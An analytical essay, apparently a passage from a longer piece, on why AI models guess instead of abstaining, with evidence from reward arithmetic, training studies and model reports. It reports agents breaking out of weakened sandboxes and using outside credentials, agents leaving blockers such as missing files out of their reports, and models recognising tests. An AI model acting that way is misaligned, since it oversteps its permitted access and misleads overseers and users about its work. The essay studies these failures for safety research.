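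The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models learned by imitating solutions that another model had written. It is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems itself and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The early stages, in which the model imitates good replies and learns which replies people prefer, generally improved abstention, though not for questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered abstention.

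Letting a reasoning model think for longer raised its accuracy but generally made it abstain even less. Yeke and colleagues later found the same with GPT-5.4 Mini and robot instructions. A carefully written prompt helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it makes a model understand its own uncertainty any better.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem remains. In November 2026, *Wrong with Confidence* reported that 75.3% of wrong answers from the models it tested expressed no doubt. When a question left out what it was about, the models either asked for clarification or answered, usually as if nothing were missing. Only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) mentioned the gap or said what the model had assumed, and 52% of the answers were wrong.

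The doubt that models did express was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader who picked the more confident-sounding one, and guessed when both sounded equally confident, would choose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing every time.

### Why guessing pays

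*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student who is unsure of an exam answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can't lower the score, so even a student who is only 2% confident should answer.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model can answer 60 questions correctly, and its guesses on the other 40 are right a tenth of the time. It scores 64 if it guesses and 60 if it abstains, so it ranks higher by guessing, despite giving 36 wrong answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), eight of the most widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for programming, all score answers this way.

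Now let a wrong answer lose k points, while abstaining still scores 0. The lawnmower faced the same choice when it had nobody to ask, so the same rule applies. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, it should answer only if

p > k / (1 + k)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only above this confidence | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
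| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | −399.40 |

The last row includes the lawnmower's penalty for killing a hedgehog. Training a model only on the scoring in the first row gives it no incentive to learn when to hold back.

Reinforcement learning with the same scoring can train a model to guess. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times, answering correctly once, answering wrongly five times and saying "I don't know" twice. The average reward is 1/8. Common training methods make an attempt more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. The right answer gets +7/8 and each of the other attempts gets −1/8. In total, the six answers get +2/8 and the two abstentions get −2/8, so training pushes the model towards answering even though five of its six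 answers were wrong. If no attempt succeeds, every reward is 0 and nothing changes, so this kind of training can make abstaining less likely but never more likely.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of existing benchmarks instead of adding new tests for made-up answers. The 100-question test shows why a new test might not help much. With ordinary scoring, guessing raises the score by 4 points. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing lowers the score by 32 points, from 60 to 28. If a developer adds up the results of nine ordinary tests and one that penalizes errors, guessing still raises the total by 4 points.

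Better scoring wouldn't fix a model that is sure of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that reports 95% confidence on an unfamiliar type of problem but is right only 60% of the time will still answer, and will lose an average of 3 points per question. The penalty teaches a model to act on the doubt it has, so it won't protect a hedgehog that the model confidently takes for leaves unless the training includes enough hedgehogs.

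### What a tenth of unanswerable problems restored

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether the training was responsible. They trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and found that this could reduce how often a model declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones.

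OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones, for example by removing a key number or adding an impossible condition. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a model didn't know the answer. A model earned 1 point for the right answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one. Any other response earned nothing.

| Model | Spoiled competition problems | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions |
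| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

Each cell shows how often the model declined to answer after ordinary training and after training with the unanswerable problems. Both cases included the instruction to say "I don't know", so permission to abstain wasn't enough by itself.

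This is the clearest evidence that the training is at fault rather than the models' capability. Each model started from the same place both times and ended up with similar mathematical ability, but three of the four went from almost never declining to declining most of the time. The exception, the smallest model, may have been too weak to tell a spoiled problem from a hard one. If so, caution requires some capability, just as the agent trained on digits needed enough data before it could learn to ask. But the smallest model was also the only one built specially for mathematics, so its size may not be the reason.

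The remedy lowered accuracy by between 3 and 10 percentage points on 40 problems from a 2023 competition, though three of the models lost nothing on a larger set of 500 problems. The reward rule may explain the loss. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and c the chance that the model's answer is right if the problem is answerable. On average, answering earns a reward of (1 − u)c and declining earns u. When a model can't tell whether a problem is answerable, u is 10%, and declining is better whenever c is below 11%. The model therefore learns to decline answerable problems it is unlikely to get right, as well as unanswerable ones. Some of the training problems were also mislabelled, since only 87% of the problems changed by o3-mini were properly unanswerable in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

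I'm more cautious about the results on factual questions, because all five of Shi and colleagues' tests with answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline everything outside mathematics would get 100% in the last column. The models may still have learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge and carried this over from mathematics to facts, as Shi and colleagues say.

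Anthropic's exercises with impossible tasks work on the same principle, and adding more of them reduced biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Including a small share of training tasks where giving up is right seems to have a large effect on both answers and actions.

### Newer models in weakened sandboxes

An agent can often correct a wrong answer later, but it usually can't undo breaking into a database. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. The agent gets a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The test measures whether the agent reaches outside and what it does if it gets there.

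Recent Claude models reached outside their sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. If the rates of reaching outside come from the same scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used what it found in roughly one in six to one in eleven of the cases where it reached outside.

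Capability rose over the same period. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The Fable and Mythos names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's stronger model also held back more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra never did.

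So more capable models aren't necessarily less cautious. These comparisons can't rule out that capability itself reduces caution, because the companies were also training their models to behave better, and that training may have more than offset any such effect. The Llama models are a cleaner comparison, but they only answered questions.

The improvement was also uneven, with severe harm in Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag test rising and falling from one Claude model to the next. An outside tester caught Mythos 5.1, which came between Mythos 5 and 5.2, exploiting a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this low in severity, but also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

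Even a steady fall in the failure rate might not make models safer. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the rate of destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations. It describes the model as Anthropic's best aligned but also the one with the greatest alignment risk, because a rare failure by a more capable model can do more damage. The rate fell by a factor of about 31, so if the average failure became about 31 times as harmful, the expected harm would be unchanged.

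O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would take a model from 25% of cases to 1%. The measures include describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, and giving it a tool for reporting a weakness. The tool seems a particularly good idea to me, because without it an agent that finds a weakness has to choose between using it and saying nothing.

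### Careful actions and incomplete reports

An agent can avoid forbidden actions and still give its user a false impression of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its two November models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this type of failure in a section on "blocker deception".

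Suppose a user asks for a summary of twelve monthly sales reports, and the file for June is missing. An agent that stops and asks for the file acts conservatively. One that summarises the other eleven and says June is missing does nearly as well. An agent that doesn't mention June would still pass a test that checks only for harmful actions, such as deleting files or breaking into systems, but the user may order stock based on the wrong total. This is the same failure as answering a question with missing context, but the user is less likely to notice it.

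This matters for every method that relies on a mentor, because people can't supply information they don't know is missing. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. If so, the models can report obstacles, and the problem is their default behaviour.

How unfinished work is scored may be part of the reason. A grader that checks only whether the summary looks complete gives full marks to an agent that leaves out what it didn't finish, and might give less to one that admits it. This is a guess about these models, since OpenAI hasn't traced the omissions to a particular reward, but it is what we would expect given that guessing can score higher than admitting uncertainty.

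### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is less reassuring if the model recognises that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say that it suspected a test, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

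Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic published how often this happened but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

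The sandbox figures allow a rough check of whether Mythos 5.2 holds back only when it suspects a test. Suppose it never used outside credentials or files when it suspected a test, but otherwise used them in 39% of scenarios, as Mythos 5 did. It would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to bring its overall rate down to 3.1%. If it suspected one in 43% of scenarios, the same overall rate would mean a rate of 5.4% in the rest, still far below 39%.

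This suggests to me that much of the improvement is real, but it doesn't prove it. The 43% comes from a different set of scenarios, and a sandbox with a convenient hole may look more like a test than most scenarios do. The tools could also miss some cases where a model suspects a test. Mythos 5 may also have behaved better when it suspected a test, in which case its true rate was above 39% and the calculation changes.

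Suspecting a test can also make a model less cautious. Mythos 5 attacked real companies because it had decided they were part of an exercise, so a model that suspects tests more often isn't necessarily safer. A model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks the consequences are real would help, and Anthropic already asks this of Claude in its written principles.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic. OpenAI reported that the new models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He expects alignment to become harder and such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks an unchanged score means OpenAI is falling behind. His argument applies to good results too, which makes it hard to refute with any test that a model can recognise. Records of ordinary use are less open to this objection. Anthropic's monitoring of such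 records for Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception, though it could have missed some.

### Memories of tasks that went well

Some agents keep learning after training by storing short notes on how they completed earlier tasks and looking up the most relevant ones when a new task arrives. The underlying model doesn't change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an agent's caution in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*.

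Agents collected notes from harmless tasks only, then were given harmful instructions and scored on how many they carried out. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. These are the results for four of the models on two of the benchmarks.

| Model | Harmful web tasks, before and after | Harmful household tasks, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% → 23% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
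| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 25.3% → 28.6% |

The notes also made the agents' instructions longer, and long instructions can make a model careless. The researchers tested for this in agents that updated their notes as they worked, by replacing the notes with extra description of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web tasks with the notes and 38% with the extra description, close to its starting rate of 37%, so the content of the notes caused the increase. Using more notes at a time made the problem worse, and the agents didn't recover as they gained more experience.

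Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes describe how to complete tasks but never when to stop. A note on lighting a stove becomes dangerous when someone asks the agent to light one beside a curtain. The arithmetic of guessing applies here too, because a memory filled only with completed tasks contains no example in which holding back was right.

Part of the increase, however, came from agents formatting their commands correctly, rather than from a loss of caution. In these cases, the notes helped an agent complete a harmful task that it had previously attempted but failed. Such cases made up 39% of those the researchers examined for Claude in the household, but only 9% on the web. An agent can therefore become more dangerous by becoming more competent, even if it is no more willing to act.

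The instructions in this study were plainly harmful, so it measures whether agents refuse, not whether they stop when unsure. I still expect the same bias towards action with an unfamiliar object. When the researchers added notes about refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer, but they also refused more harmless ones. Remembering a refusal evidently doesn't teach an agent to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones, just as fine-tuning some robots to abstain didn't teach them to check the scene.

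### Which habits spread during training

Reinforcement learning can favour a model that reasons about how to get reward, or one that behaves in ways that earn reward without reasoning about it. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to work out when training favours each kind. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 attempts spread evenly over ten environments. A habit rewarded in only one environment has 1,000 chances to be reinforced. With 1,000 environments, it has only ten. A strategy rewarded in every environment has 10,000 chances in both cases. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win out if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it wins out and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in how common the strategy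 is at the start requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

The hypothesis matters for caution, although the toy model isn't about caution. If every environment rewards only finished tasks, then pressing on is rewarded in all of them, and by the same reasoning more varied training would strengthen that strategy. Adding unanswerable problems to one kind of exercise might then produce caution only in that kind of exercise. Developers would do better to put impossible tasks, missing files and things that belong to somebody else into many different environments, so that checking before acting is rewarded in all of them.

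Even that might not produce the caution they want. An agent could learn to check whether holding back is safer, or to work out whether the grader rewards holding back. The two agents would behave the same in every exercise where the grader rewards caution. To tell them apart, a tester would have to give the agent an unfamiliar folder in a task where it has good reason to think only speed counts, and see whether it still asks before deleting anything.
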